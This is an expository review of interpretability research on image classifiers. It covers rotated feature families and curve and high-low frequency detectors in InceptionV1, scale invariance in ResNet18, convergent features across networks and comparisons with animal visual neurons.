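The reverse pattern turns features without a preferred angle into features with one. In mixed3a, black-and-white and colour features that are mostly insensitive to angle combine into units that detect black-and-white on one side and colour on the other. Later units combine these into detectors for a black-and-white centre with colour around it, or the other way round.

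When both layers contain families of units, the connection between two units depends on how they are related. A colour centre-surround unit excites the unit for the same hue in the next layer and tends to inhibit those for slightly different hues. Connections between curve detectors follow a similar rule for angles. Colour contrasts across a vertical line excite the detector for that line, whatever the hues, while colour changes along the line inhibit it.

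Some circuits also recur at a larger scale. The arrangement that turns small curves into a small circle between conv2d2 and mixed3a appears again between mixed3b and mixed4a, where it turns large curves into a large circle. The later circle feature covers a wider area than the earlier one but is no more complex.

### Testing the families

People are good at seeing patterns in collections of pictures, so Olah and colleagues looked for a testable prediction. If InceptionV1 really learns families of rotated copies, a network with rotation built in should learn similar features. They trained one, roughly based on InceptionV1, in which half of the units came in 16 rotated copies with matching weights and the other half were invariant to rotation. In mixed3b, it learned detectors for curves, boundaries, parted fur and divots (sharp curves that stick out) much like those in InceptionV1.

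The evidence here is that the network filled these positions with the same kinds of feature, not that it contained rotated copies, which its design guaranteed. But the researchers who made the prediction also judged the resemblance, and their untuned network had what they called "abysmal" accuracy. The result shows that such features can form under this constraint, but not that they would in a network that classifies well.

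Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, replaced inspection by eye with an automatic measure. For channel *c* and rotation *g*, their score is

$$E_c(g)=\max_{c'}\;\rho\big(f_c(g\cdot x),\;g\cdot f_{c'}(x)\big)$$

where ρ is the correlation between two grids of responses. The measure rotates the image, records the channel's responses, and looks for any channel whose responses to the original image match them after the same rotation. A separate invariance score considers only the same channel.

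A small network trained on handwritten digits had much higher equivariance than invariance in its early and middle layers, which suggests that rotated copies of a feature occupy separate channels. The result was about the same whether the training digits were upright or rotated, so the copies do not seem to depend on a task that involves rotation. Six large ImageNet networks, including a later version of Inception, also had more equivariance than invariance in their early layers, and the gap was smaller in the late layers.

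The gap somewhat overstates the evidence for equivariance. The equivariance score takes the best match among all the channels, so it cannot fall below the score for a single channel that ignores rotation, and a layer with hundreds of channels will contain some good matches by chance. The method also works only for quarter turns, so it cannot check the smaller rotations between members of a family such as the curve detectors.

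*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) appears to contradict these results. It reports that ordinary networks trained on rotated digits did not become more equivariant from layer to layer during training. However, the test rotated each channel's responses and compared them with the same channel's responses to the rotated image. A family of rotated detectors would fail that test, because rotating the image moves the response to a different channel. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) used a more flexible test that learned from data how a layer's responses change when the image does. They found simple, predictable changes in most layers. That supports equivariance in the general sense, but a layer's responses can change predictably even if the layer contains no transformed copies of single units.

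### Scale in ResNet18

A network has to recognise a dog whether it is near or far away, but the detectors for its large and small versions usually lie in different layers. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, investigated whether skip connections help to combine them. In ResNet18, these connections add each channel of the input to a block of layers to the same channel of the block's result. If a channel detects a small spotted texture in the input and a large one in the result, the sum will respond to both sizes.

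Longon made an optimised picture for each channel at three points: the block's input, its result before the addition, and its output after it. A channel counted as scale invariant if it met two conditions:

1. Doubling the size of the input channel's picture raised the response of the channel before the addition.
2. After the addition, the channel responded about equally to the input picture and the pre-addition picture, with a ratio between 2/3 and 3/2.

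For example, responses of 4 and 5 have a ratio of 0.8, which meets the second condition. Most of the channels that passed were in two intermediate blocks, 23 in one and 46 in the other, or about 18% of each block's channels. They included detectors for cylinders at particular angles, a spotted texture and a complex curve. An earlier block had six passing channels, and another had two.

To test whether the network uses the scale-invariant channels, Longon replaced the output of each one with its average value and measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs, both unchanged and enlarged by cropping away 10% to 50% of their width and height. For comparison, Longon did the same to an equal number of random channels that had failed the conditions. Relative to replacing the random channels' outputs, replacing those of the scale-invariant channels reduced accuracy more on enlarged photographs than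 on unchanged ones. The difference was small but appeared at every level of enlargement in both blocks.

This is more direct evidence of use than the census, though Longon calls it tentative. Any increase, however small, satisfies the first condition, and both conditions rely on optimised pictures instead of a wide range of photographs. Longon also did not trace the weights to check whether the large detector uses an enlarged version of the small detector's circuit, as the circle detectors in InceptionV1 do. If the result holds, a single ResNet channel can combine features from different depths, and its layer number is a weaker guide to its complexity than in a network without skip connections.

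### How firm are the groups?

The Circuits researchers describe their families of neurons as ad hoc. They suspect that some reflect real divisions in the network, while others are merely convenient or are groupings they have little confidence in. They compare the work to Mendeleev's sorting of the elements, which was useful before a theory explained it, but acknowledge that their own groups may be partly arbitrary.

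The amount of evidence also varies widely between units. Some later received whole articles, while many got only a few minutes of attention. Many units in mixed3b fit no group. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision.

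The circuit diagrams also simplify the network by showing a unit's strongest connections and leaving out many weaker ones. Many units in mixed3a and mixed3b receive their input through a 1×1 layer that reduces the number of channels before a 5×5 filter. The researchers multiply the two sets of weights and ignore the ReLU between them, so the printed weights only approximate what the network computes.

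Automatic labels may not settle what a unit detects. Network Dissection labels units by comparing their responses with marked regions in photographs. It matched one mixed3b unit most closely with cats, but the researchers think the unit detects whiskers that point left.

In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) found better support for some of the groups, whose units are concentrated in one of the parallel branches of mixed3a or mixed3b. All nine units in mixed3a that compare black-and-white with colour are in the 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 units. If the units were spread at random, the chance of this would be less than one in 100 million. All 30 curve-related units in mixed3b are in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480 units, which is even less likely to be a coincidence.

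Filter size might explain part of this, since a 5×5 filter has more room for a curve. But mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with fairly similar features, and the 5×5 branch has no curve detectors in mixed3a and no colour detectors in mixed3b. The check is not fully independent of the original sorting, because the researchers also looked at weights when grouping the units, and those weights differ visibly between branches.

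## Curve detectors: what they respond to and how they are wired

Ten of the curve-related units in mixed3b are curve detectors, each responding to curves at a different angle. Researchers have tested them more thoroughly than any other units in InceptionV1. The Circuits researchers chose them as a test case in the dispute over whether networks contain meaningful features. Almost everyone in the field accepts that first layers contain edge filters, and a curve detector is only slightly more complex than an edge filter. Curves are also easy to draw, and mixed3b is close enough to the input that researchers can trace its connections back to the pixels. These are good reasons to start with curves, but they also make the ten units an unrepresentative sample of the network.

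According to Olah and colleagues, curve detectors respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. The widest receptive field in mixed3b is 91 pixels, too small for a whole circle of that radius, so each unit detects an arc. Units that detect straight lines, sharp corners, or larger shapes made of curves, such as circles and spirals, do not count as curve detectors.

### Four claims and seven arguments

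The researchers divide the statement that these units detect curves into four claims:

1. Causality: the units respond to curves themselves, and not to something that usually accompanies curves.
2. Generality: they respond to a wide variety of curves, whatever the colour, brightness or texture, and tolerate a wide range of radii.
3. Purity: they have no meaningful second function.
4. Family: together, the ten units cover every angle.

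The purity claim allows for weak responses to edges and angles, which the researchers regard as a natural result of how the units detect curves. This makes the claim harder to refute, because a weak response to almost any shape could count as a response to a poor curve. The claim is convincing only if the response grows steadily as a shape becomes more like a curve. None of the four claims concerns how much the network relies on these units to label photographs.

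The table gives the findings behind the seven arguments of Olah and colleagues, none of which is specific to curves:

| Argument | Finding |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Optimising an image to excite a unit reliably produces curves |
| Dataset examples | The strongest responses come from curves at the expected angle, and moderate ones from poorer curves |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite a unit near its own angle, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly |
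| Joint tuning | Rotating a photograph moves the response from one unit to the next |
| Implementation | The weights leading into a unit describe a way of detecting curves |
| Use | Later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes draw on the curve units |
| Hand-set weights | A network with weights written by hand behaves much like the original |

When the researchers added a diversity term, which would probably have exposed a second trigger of similar strength, the optimised pictures still contained curves. But such pictures show only the strongest responses. A unit could respond strongly to clear curves and weakly to something unrelated, and weak responses are far more common. The researchers therefore studied one unit, number 379, across its full range of responses.

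### Unit 379 on photographs

Unit 379 produces a positive output for only 11% of the image crops in the dataset. Before the ReLU, its average value is about −200. The researchers looked at these earlier values because they show how close the unit came to responding, which the ReLU hides. They sampled crops at random from different parts of the range:

| Value before the ReLU | Typical crops |
|---|---|
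| Strongly positive | Curves much like the optimised picture |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, at a slightly wrong angle or otherwise flawed |
| Near zero | Mostly straight lines or images without arcs, and some curves about 45° from the unit's angle |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° from the unit's angle |

The gradual change from good curves to poor ones supports the purity claim. However, many of the crops with the strongest responses show clocks, so the photographs alone cannot rule out a clock detector.

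To find out which part of a crop caused the response, the researchers multiplied the output of every mixed3a unit, at every position, by its weight into unit 379. For example, three units with outputs of 4, 2 and 5 and weights of 3, −1 and 0 contribute 12, −2 and 0. They then made an optimised picture of the inputs with large positive or negative contributions. The pictures showed the curves in the crops. The calculation is approximate because it treats unit 379 as a weighted sum of the mixed3a outputs, although there is another ReLU in between.

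The researchers also compared the unit with human judgement. One of them labelled more than 800 crops without seeing the unit's responses to them. The sample contained a fixed number of crops from each interval of 100 on the activation scale, and there were four possible labels:

- Curve, for an arc at the unit's angle that spans most of the crop.
- Imperfect curve, for an arc with at least one significant defect.
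- Opposing curve, for an arc more than 45° from the unit's angle.
- Unrelated, for a crop with no curve.

The labels separated cleanly by activation, with curves at the top, but the unit also responded to many crops in which the labeller had found no curve. Contribution pictures revealed faint curves in many of these crops. After looking at hundreds of curves, the labeller had begun to see after-images and could not always tell a faint curve from an illusion. The researchers suggest that the unit is better than a person at detecting curves in such cases.

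The pictures are not enough to support that conclusion. A contribution picture is made up of mixed3a features, and those with the most influence on unit 379 are mainly smaller curves and lines. The picture would therefore tend to show a curve whenever the unit responded, even if the photograph didn't contain one. Several independent labellers would have been a better check.

### How much of the response comes from curves?

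Strong responses are rare. Positive activations follow an exponential distribution, so each equal increase in activation makes crops less common by the same factor. If one in ten positive responses exceeds 100, for instance, one in a hundred exceeds 200. The strong responses to clear curves are too rare to see on an ordinary histogram of activations.

The researchers argue that frequency is a poor measure of importance, because a response close to zero has little effect on the next layer. They instead weighted each activation by its size, which gives its contribution to the unit's average output. For example, if 890 out of 1,000 crops produce an activation of 0, 100 produce 10 and 10 produce 300, the ten strongest responses come from only 1% of the crops but account for 75% of the total activation (3,000 out of 4,000).

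On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's expected activation. The researchers consider this consistent with a curve detector and attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that trigger the unit by mistake. But 45% is a large share to explain this way, and the figure comes from one unit and one labeller. The result supports the claim that curves are the unit's main trigger much more strongly than the claim that they are its only trigger.

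Precision is the share of a detector's positive responses that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. The researchers did not publish a precision-recall curve, because crops with little or no response are so common that mistakes in labelling them would dominate the result. Suppose a million crops include 1,000 clear curves and the unit detects all of them. If the labeller wrongly marks 0.5% of the other crops as curves, there will be about 5,000 false curves, and the unit's recall will appear to be about 1,000 out of 6,000, or 17%.

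When the researchers adjusted their labels for how common each activation level is, most of the crops labelled as curves produced weak responses or none. Labelling errors may explain much of this, but the unit may also miss many real curves. The experiment gives good evidence that a strong response indicates a curve, but it doesn't show how often the unit responds strongly to curves.

### Drawn curves

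Photographs are not labelled with the angle and radius of their curves, so the researchers drew their own, a method they borrowed from neuroscience. They varied the angle and curvature and recorded each unit's response to every combination. These simple drawings activated the units by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image in the dataset. The drawings that activated a unit most had an angle and curvature similar to those in its optimised picture.

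The responses to drawn curves are probably the best evidence for causality. The experiments with covered patches cast doubt on how well optimised pictures help people identify causes, but a drawn curve contains no clock face or wheel that could explain the response. The drawings also support generality, since the units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, whether or not the shapes were filled or coloured. Olah and colleagues note, however, that the units respond somewhat more when the two sides of a curve differ in colour.

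A tightly curved line excited a unit over a wider range of angles than a nearly straight one did, because a tighter curve turns through more angles over the same length. A 60-pixel arc turns through about 57° with a radius of 60 pixels and about 115° with a radius of 30.

The same experiment also showed that, within the range of curves that excited a unit, some tiny changes in angle or curvature made its response fall sharply. Differences that a person could barely perceive moved the response by several standard deviations. The researchers found the same serious weakness in other families, including the Gabor-like units of conv2d1. They varied only two properties, and suspect that changing individual pixels would reveal even worse cases. The generality claim is therefore true of curves on average, but a curve at the right angle and radius can still fail to produce a strong response.

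### Curves or angles?

The units also respond partially to straight edges within a narrow range of angles. A straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius, so some response is expected. But the units might also respond this way if they detected any shape that contains an edge at the right angle.

To test this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines and rotated them in the same way as the curves. The plotted responses formed two thin bands, each marking the rotations at which one of the lines ran along the tangent of the unit's preferred curve. The response was strongest where the bands met, because the angle as a whole looked most like the curve there.

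They then drew a series of shapes that changed gradually from an angle to a smooth arc. The peak response rose at every step, and activity gradually filled the space between the two bands. Rounding the corner would not have raised the response if the unit needed only a straight edge at the right angle. The response had to rise steadily for the purity claim to hold, and the rise suggests that the response to angles is a weaker form of the response to curves. But the researchers could not draw every possible shape, so another kind of image could still excite the units for a different reason.

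### Ten units and their angles

For the joint tuning test, the researchers took photographs that strongly activated one curve unit, rotated them in steps and recorded the responses of all ten units. Each unit's response formed a bell shape around its own angle, and as one unit stopped responding, the next began. This is good evidence that the ten units detect rotated versions of the same feature, because the test used the same photographs throughout.

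The ten units are unevenly spaced by angle; even spacing would put them 36° apart. A radial tuning curve plots a unit's response as distance from the centre, at the angle of the curve shown to it. The plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom.

Part of the explanation is that mixed3b also has double-curve units, which respond to curves at two very different angles and help fill the gaps. But a response from one of these units does not show which of the two angles is present, so later layers need information from other units to tell them apart. The double-curve units also limit the purity claim, which applies to ten units that the researchers selected for responding to one angle each, not to all the units that the layer uses to detect curves.

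Later work has looked for curve features spread over several units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder to find features that fill several gaps in the set of known curve detectors. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the separate detectors as fragments of one continuous representation of angle. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* shows that radial tuning curves also work for features in transformers.

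### The perpendicular lines

Images optimised to activate curve units contain many short lines at right angles to the curve, both inside and outside it. Adding such lines to a curve slightly increases the response. This effect is called combing, and nobody knows why it occurs. It appears in curve detectors from many networks, including some trained on Places, and in units for straight lines and other shapes made of lines. An experiment on a cell in a monkey's visual cortex produced a similar image.

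The researchers suggest four possible explanations:

- Many important curves in photographs have lines across them, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock.
- Combing may make the curve units useful for detecting fur.
- A curve may stand out more clearly against perpendicular lines than against a plain background, because the change in angle is greater.
- Combing may be a side effect of a convenient way to build the detector.

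The last explanation is the most specific. A curve detector has to distinguish a single curve from one stripe in a repeating texture, so parallel lines beside the curve should reduce its response, but only up to a point. The network could achieve this by having a unit for perpendicular lines excite the curve detector and having parallel lines inhibit that unit. Suppose the perpendicular-line unit normally contributes 1. Parallel stripes, however strong, can only lower its contribution to 0, because a ReLU has no negative outputs. Real perpendicular lines would raise the contribution above 1 and produce combing. Perpendicular lines in conv2d0 do inhibit edge detectors in conv2d1, which fits this explanation, but the researchers have no clear favourite among the four.

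The researchers built a prototype that traces the curves in a photograph by drawing the features that activate the curve units. It separated lines and curves clearly, but combing added unwanted perpendicular strokes. They believe conventional curve-tracing software would probably do better.

### From edges to curves

The network builds its curve detectors over several layers. Edge detectors in the first two layers combine to form detectors for lines and small curves in conv2d2. These combine into detectors for larger curves in mixed3a, which combine with line detectors to form the ten curve detectors in mixed3b.

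| Layer | Curve units | Response to the opposite curve |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | Small curves, some of them several curves nested inside one another, and edges with short lines across them | Weak |
| mixed3a | Larger single curves | Weak |
| mixed3b | The ten main curve units | None visible |

The nested curves in conv2d2 have the same angle but different radii. The researchers believe these curves help later units tolerate a wide range of radii.

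The opposite of a curve is the same curve rotated by 180°, so an arch and a bowl are opposites. The researchers call a weak response to the opposite curve an echo. An arch and a bowl both run horizontally at their midpoints, so a detector that depends partly on horizontal edges will respond a little to both. The echoes have disappeared by mixed3b.

The hierarchy from conv2d2 to mixed3b is therefore fairly modest. All three layers detect curves, and the deeper ones differ mainly in detecting larger curves, tolerating a wider range of radii and better rejecting the opposite curve.

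### Reading the weights

Because the curve units are in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, the connection from one mixed3a unit to one curve unit is a grid of 25 weights, one for each position. When the two units detect curves at the same angle, the positive weights lie along an arc of that shape. Olah and colleagues interpret this as a test for a "tangent curve" at each point of the arc. When the mixed3a unit detects the opposite curve, the weights along the arc are negative.

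The grids below show simplified weights for a mixed3b unit that detects arches. The real weights vary in size, and small negative values surround the positive arc.

| Row | From the early arch unit | From the early bowl unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 1 0 | 0 −1 −1 −1 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 0 0 1 | −1 0 0 0 −1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |

Suppose that, wherever a line passes, each early unit gives 1 for a piece of its own curve, 0.2 for a piece of the opposite curve (the echo) and 0.4 for a piece of a straight horizontal line. The later unit then responds to four drawings as follows:

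| Drawing | From early arches | From early bowls | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch that follows the positive weights | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Very flat arch along row 2 | 3 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Straight line along row 2 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Bowl with its ends in row 3 and its base in row 4 | 0.4 | −2 | 0 |

The flat arch gives a weaker response because it misses the two ends of the arc. The bowl gives no response because the early bowl unit subtracts more than the echo adds. This could explain how the network removes echoes between mixed3a and mixed3b. The straight line also cancels out here, but the cancellation must be incomplete in the real network, since the curve units respond partially to some straight edges.

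The grids also change systematically with the angle between the two units. If the early unit's curve is tilted slightly anticlockwise, its positive weights are often stronger on the left of the arch, where the line slopes upwards to the right and the tilted curve fits better.

Ten early and ten late curve units have 100 grids between them, with 2,500 weights in total. If every grid depended only on the angle between its two units, apart from a rotation, there would be only ten different grids to understand. Olah and colleagues illustrate this pattern with four curve units at right angles to one another, and the grids rotate along with the units. They picked these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the illustration shows the pattern at its clearest.

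A later experiment on another network supports the idea that networks handle rotation and size differently. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a method that removes weights from a network while preserving one unit's responses to a chosen set of images. The images were 90° arcs of different sizes and rotations, and a second set replaced each arc with a matching right-angled corner. Arcs at different rotations depended on separate sets of weights, while arcs of different sizes at the same rotation depended on a shared set. This is what one would expect if the network combined different early detectors for each angle but used the same ones across radii.

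### Limits of the weight grids

Like the other circuit diagrams for this layer, the 5×5 grids show the product of two sets of weights, which *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) calls expanded weights. The grids skip the 1×1 bottleneck between mixed3a and the 5×5 filters because the bottleneck's channels often respond to several unrelated things.

Expanded weights can be misleading because they ignore the ReLU in the bottleneck. Suppose an early unit with an output of 2 feeds one bottleneck channel with a weight of +1 and another with a weight of −1, and a later unit adds the two channels together. The expanded weight is 1 − 1 = 0, which suggests the early unit has no effect. But the ReLU turns the second channel's −2 into 0, so the later unit receives 2. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in boundary detectors when they expanded the weights across a whole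 layer. A similar error seems less likely for the curve units because their grids are orderly, but it is still possible.

The number of weights is a further difficulty. With 256 input channels and 25 positions, each curve unit has 6,400 expanded weights. Researchers usually examine the largest ones, and the grids for ten channels would show only 250. Olah and colleagues found no sign of a second trigger among the curve units' weights, but say they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. These could matter in combination, since a thousand active inputs with weights of 0.01 have as much influence as ten equally active inputs with weights of 1. *Visualizing Weights* leaves open how much of a unit's behaviour depends on small weights, and suggests that polysemantic units are a reason to take their possible influence seriously.

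In mixed4a, the network uses the curve units from mixed3b to build spirals, boundaries and the first three-dimensional shapes. Mixed4a also has its own curve units, but the researchers think that most of these detect parts of particular objects. One of them, unit 406, seems to detect upward-facing curves but also responds at two other angles. Photographs suggest why, since it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. It could be called an impure curve detector or a good detector of tilted circles, and the researchers admit that the choice is partly a matter of judgement.

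### A copy with weights set by hand

The researchers might have imagined the pattern they found in thousands of weights, so they tried to build the curve detectors themselves as a check. They used a small Python program to set the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, following their own account of how Gabor filters become lines, early curves and finally curves, without copying any weights from InceptionV1. In his 2020 talk, Olah described the result as a "clean room" reimplementation.

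In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the artificial and natural curve units on drawn curves and found that they gave approximately the same responses across a range of angles and radii. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but a short program can write them because the units come in families of rotated copies.

The copy is strong evidence that the researchers' account is detailed enough to work, because a vague description would not have been enough to set every weight. It also shows that lines and early curves, arranged this way, are enough to produce the observed tuning to angle and radius.

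It does not show that InceptionV1 does nothing else. Consider two detectors:

$$f(x)=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad g(x)=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2+x_3)$$

Here $x_1$ measures the evidence for a curve, $x_2$ the evidence for its opposite, and $x_3$ some texture. The two detectors give identical results on every drawing without that texture, but they can differ on photographs. The hand-set copy differs from the original network in something like this way, because it handles changes in colour and texture less well. *Curve Circuits* mentions that shape units take input from increasingly sophisticated texture and colour units from layer to layer, which may be part of what the copy lacks. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of research questions, still includes as open problems how well people can write curve detectors by hand and whether they can include colour.

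Some of the small weights the researchers could not explain may therefore give the original units the tolerance to colour and texture that makes them useful on photographs. If so, the copy captures the shape of the feature better than it captures how the original units find that shape in a real scene.

### The cost of ten units

The researchers expected to understand the curve family in a week, but it took months. If every ten units took just one month, the roughly 10,000 units of InceptionV1 would take more than 80 years. This estimate is too high, because the researchers spent part of the time developing methods that apply to other units, and one explanation can often cover a whole family. They also say they understood the basics of the curve units at first glance, from optimised pictures and photographs. Further work confirmed that first impression, but also revealed the units' sensitivity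 to tiny changes, which a quick look would probably have missed.

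## High-low frequency detectors and the comparison with animal vision

The Circuits researchers found fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. "Frequency" here means spatial frequency, the number of changes between light and dark in a given width. One might expect a vision network to learn curve detectors, but nobody had predicted these units, so they are a good test of whether the methods used on curves work for less intuitive features. They also raise the question of whether other networks, and animals, have the same feature.

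### What the fifteen units respond to

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) tested these units in much the same way as curve detectors. The optimised pictures always contained a contrast between fine and coarse patterns, even with a diversity term. Many of the photographs that activated the units most showed a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as the head feathers of a hummingbird or the mesh of a microphone. Others showed the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The units are not boundary detectors, because some of these photographs have a change in texture but no boundary between objects.

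The researchers also drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied the angle of the images and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

### Two groups of inputs

The weights from conv2d2 suggest that a high-low frequency detector gets its preferred angle from the way it arranges earlier units that have none, rather than from units that already have one. The strongest inputs to every detector come from the same two groups of units, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. At positions where one group excites a detector, the other inhibits it.

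Schubert and colleagues separated the groups with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights by a few repeated patterns:

$$w_{k,c}(u,v)\approx h_c\,H_k(u,v)+l_c\,L_k(u,v)$$

The left side is the weight from channel *c* of conv2d2 to detector *k* at position (*u*, *v*). The non-negative numbers $h_c$ and $l_c$ give the channel's share in the fine and coarse groups, and are the same for every detector. The grids $H_k$ and $L_k$, whose entries can be positive or negative, set the arrangement for detector *k*. The formula replaces the 2,880 grids of weights between the 192 channels and 15 detectors with 30 grids and two lists of 192 numbers.

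A factorisation into two groups returns two groups for any weights, so the researchers tested the groups on drawn textures. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and both mostly ignored the angle of the texture.

A simplified detector has two positions, left and right. Its weights from the fine group are +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and its weights from the coarse group are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Suppose each group outputs 1 for its own kind of texture and 0 for the other.

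| Left side | Right side | From the fine group | From the coarse group | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Coarse | Fine | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Fine | Fine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the same weights to the top and bottom produces a detector for vertical changes. Olah and colleagues think this is probably the simplest kind of equivariant circuit, because the inputs stay the same and only the arrangement of the weights rotates.

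The two groups do not account for everything. Unit 181 in conv2d2 already detects a contrast between two textures, but its weights to a high-low detector follow the pattern of the fine group, perhaps because the unit responds more strongly to fine textures. If the detector used the contrast directly, these weights should form a positive stripe along the boundary. The groups may also look cleaner because the inputs pass through a 1×1 bottleneck, which forces many channels to share a few patterns of weights. However, Schubert and colleagues found similar groups in networks without this bottleneck.

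### Finding the edge of an object

When a camera focuses on a bird, the feathers are sharp and the background is often blurred, so the change in texture marks the bird's outline. The network appears to use the high-low detectors mainly to find such outlines. Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the strongest overall connections to them, eight help detect boundaries.

Boundary detectors can respond regardless of which side has the fine texture because they combine input from high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways. Unit 345 in mixed3b, which detects vertical boundaries, receives strong excitation from both left-facing and right-facing detectors. In the simplified example, a unit that adds the outputs of two opposite detectors gives 2 when fine texture is beside coarse texture, in either order, and 0 when the texture is uniform.

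High-low frequency detectors can also inhibit a later unit, through negative weights, where part of an object should be continuous, so that a boundary there reduces the unit's response. All this evidence comes from reading weights, since Schubert and colleagues did not silence the detectors.

### Do other networks learn the same units?

In 2020, Olah and colleagues had anecdotal evidence of both curve and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Schubert and colleagues later added InceptionV4. They found high-low frequency detectors in four networks, between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. The exact angles varied between networks, but each network's family of detectors covered the full circle. Schubert and colleagues also factorised the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and in each network found a fine and a coarse group with nearly opposite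 weights. A version of AlexNet trained on Places had at least three candidate units.

The similar weights are better evidence than the similar pictures, because they suggest that the networks build the feature in the same way. But the researchers looked for matches to units they already knew, so the examples do not show how much of one network recurs in others.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, had measured this for whole layers. They trained four networks much like AlexNet on ImageNet, with the same design but different random starting weights, and all four reached an accuracy of between 58.6% and 58.9%. They then recorded every unit's responses to the ImageNet validation photographs and calculated the correlation between each unit in one network and each unit in the same layer of another:

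$$c_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_i-\mu_i)(Y_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}$$

Here $X_i$ and $Y_j$ are the responses of the two units, μ is a unit's average response and σ its standard deviation. Some units had almost perfect counterparts. Others had none with a correlation above 0.5, and the share of these unmatched units depended strongly on the layer:

| Convolutional layer | Units without a match |
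|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A second measure, mutual information, gave much the same matches in the layers they compared.

An unmatched unit can still detect something that the other network represents. Suppose it responds to an equal mixture of five uncorrelated features, each of which has its own unit in the other network. Its correlation with each of those five units is only 1/√5, about 0.45, although together they predict it perfectly. Li and colleagues tested for this by predicting each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that kept most weights near zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough for a fairly good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. The networks therefore seem to share small groups of features but divide them among units differently. Predictions for the later layers were poor even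 without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not know why.

These results help explain why well-studied families can recur even though many single units do not. AlexNet's high-low detectors are in its second convolutional layer, where most units had a match. Two networks could also have the same family of detectors at slightly different angles, which would lower the correlation between single units. However, a high correlation does not guarantee that two units detect the same thing. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur detector and a detector for a dog's body, which would often respond to the same photographs.

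### Images made for real neurons

Olah and colleagues thought the best evidence for universal features would be a feature that researchers discovered in artificial networks and then found in animals. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. For curves, the biological discovery came first. Pasupathy and Connor reported in 2001 that cells in V4, an intermediate visual area in monkeys, respond to boundaries of a particular curvature at a particular position on a shape. The curve units in InceptionV1 are similar, but they respond to an arc wherever it is on the object.

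Experiments like these require the researcher to guess which shapes to draw. Feature visualisation avoids the guess, but it needs a gradient, which nobody can calculate for a living cell. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, solved this by building a model of the cells:

1. They showed 5,000 photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex.
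2. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each cell's responses, and used gradient ascent to make an image that excited the model of the cell as much as possible.
3. Over the following days, they showed these images to the same cells.

They did this for 150 cells in each of five mice. Many of the optimised images contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes instead of Gabor patterns. In one mouse, 131 of the 150 cells responded more strongly to their optimised image than to the best Gabor pattern, and 114 did so when it was compared with the best matching patch from 5,000 new photographs. The Gabor filters of a network's first layer therefore poorly describe what excites many cells in mouse V1.

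Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a similar approach to push the activity of chosen sites in monkey V4 above its natural range. They modelled each site using AlexNet's internal responses, according to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024), which reuses recordings from three of the monkeys. This suggests that AlexNet and V4 share some features, though matching a single V4 cell may take a combination of AlexNet units.

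A network can predict the responses of visual neurons well and still differ from them. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images in primary visual cortex* (2019) compared how well different layers of VGG predict the responses of cells in monkey V1. The fifth convolutional layer, not the first, was the best predictor, and a network trained directly on the cells' responses predicted them better still.

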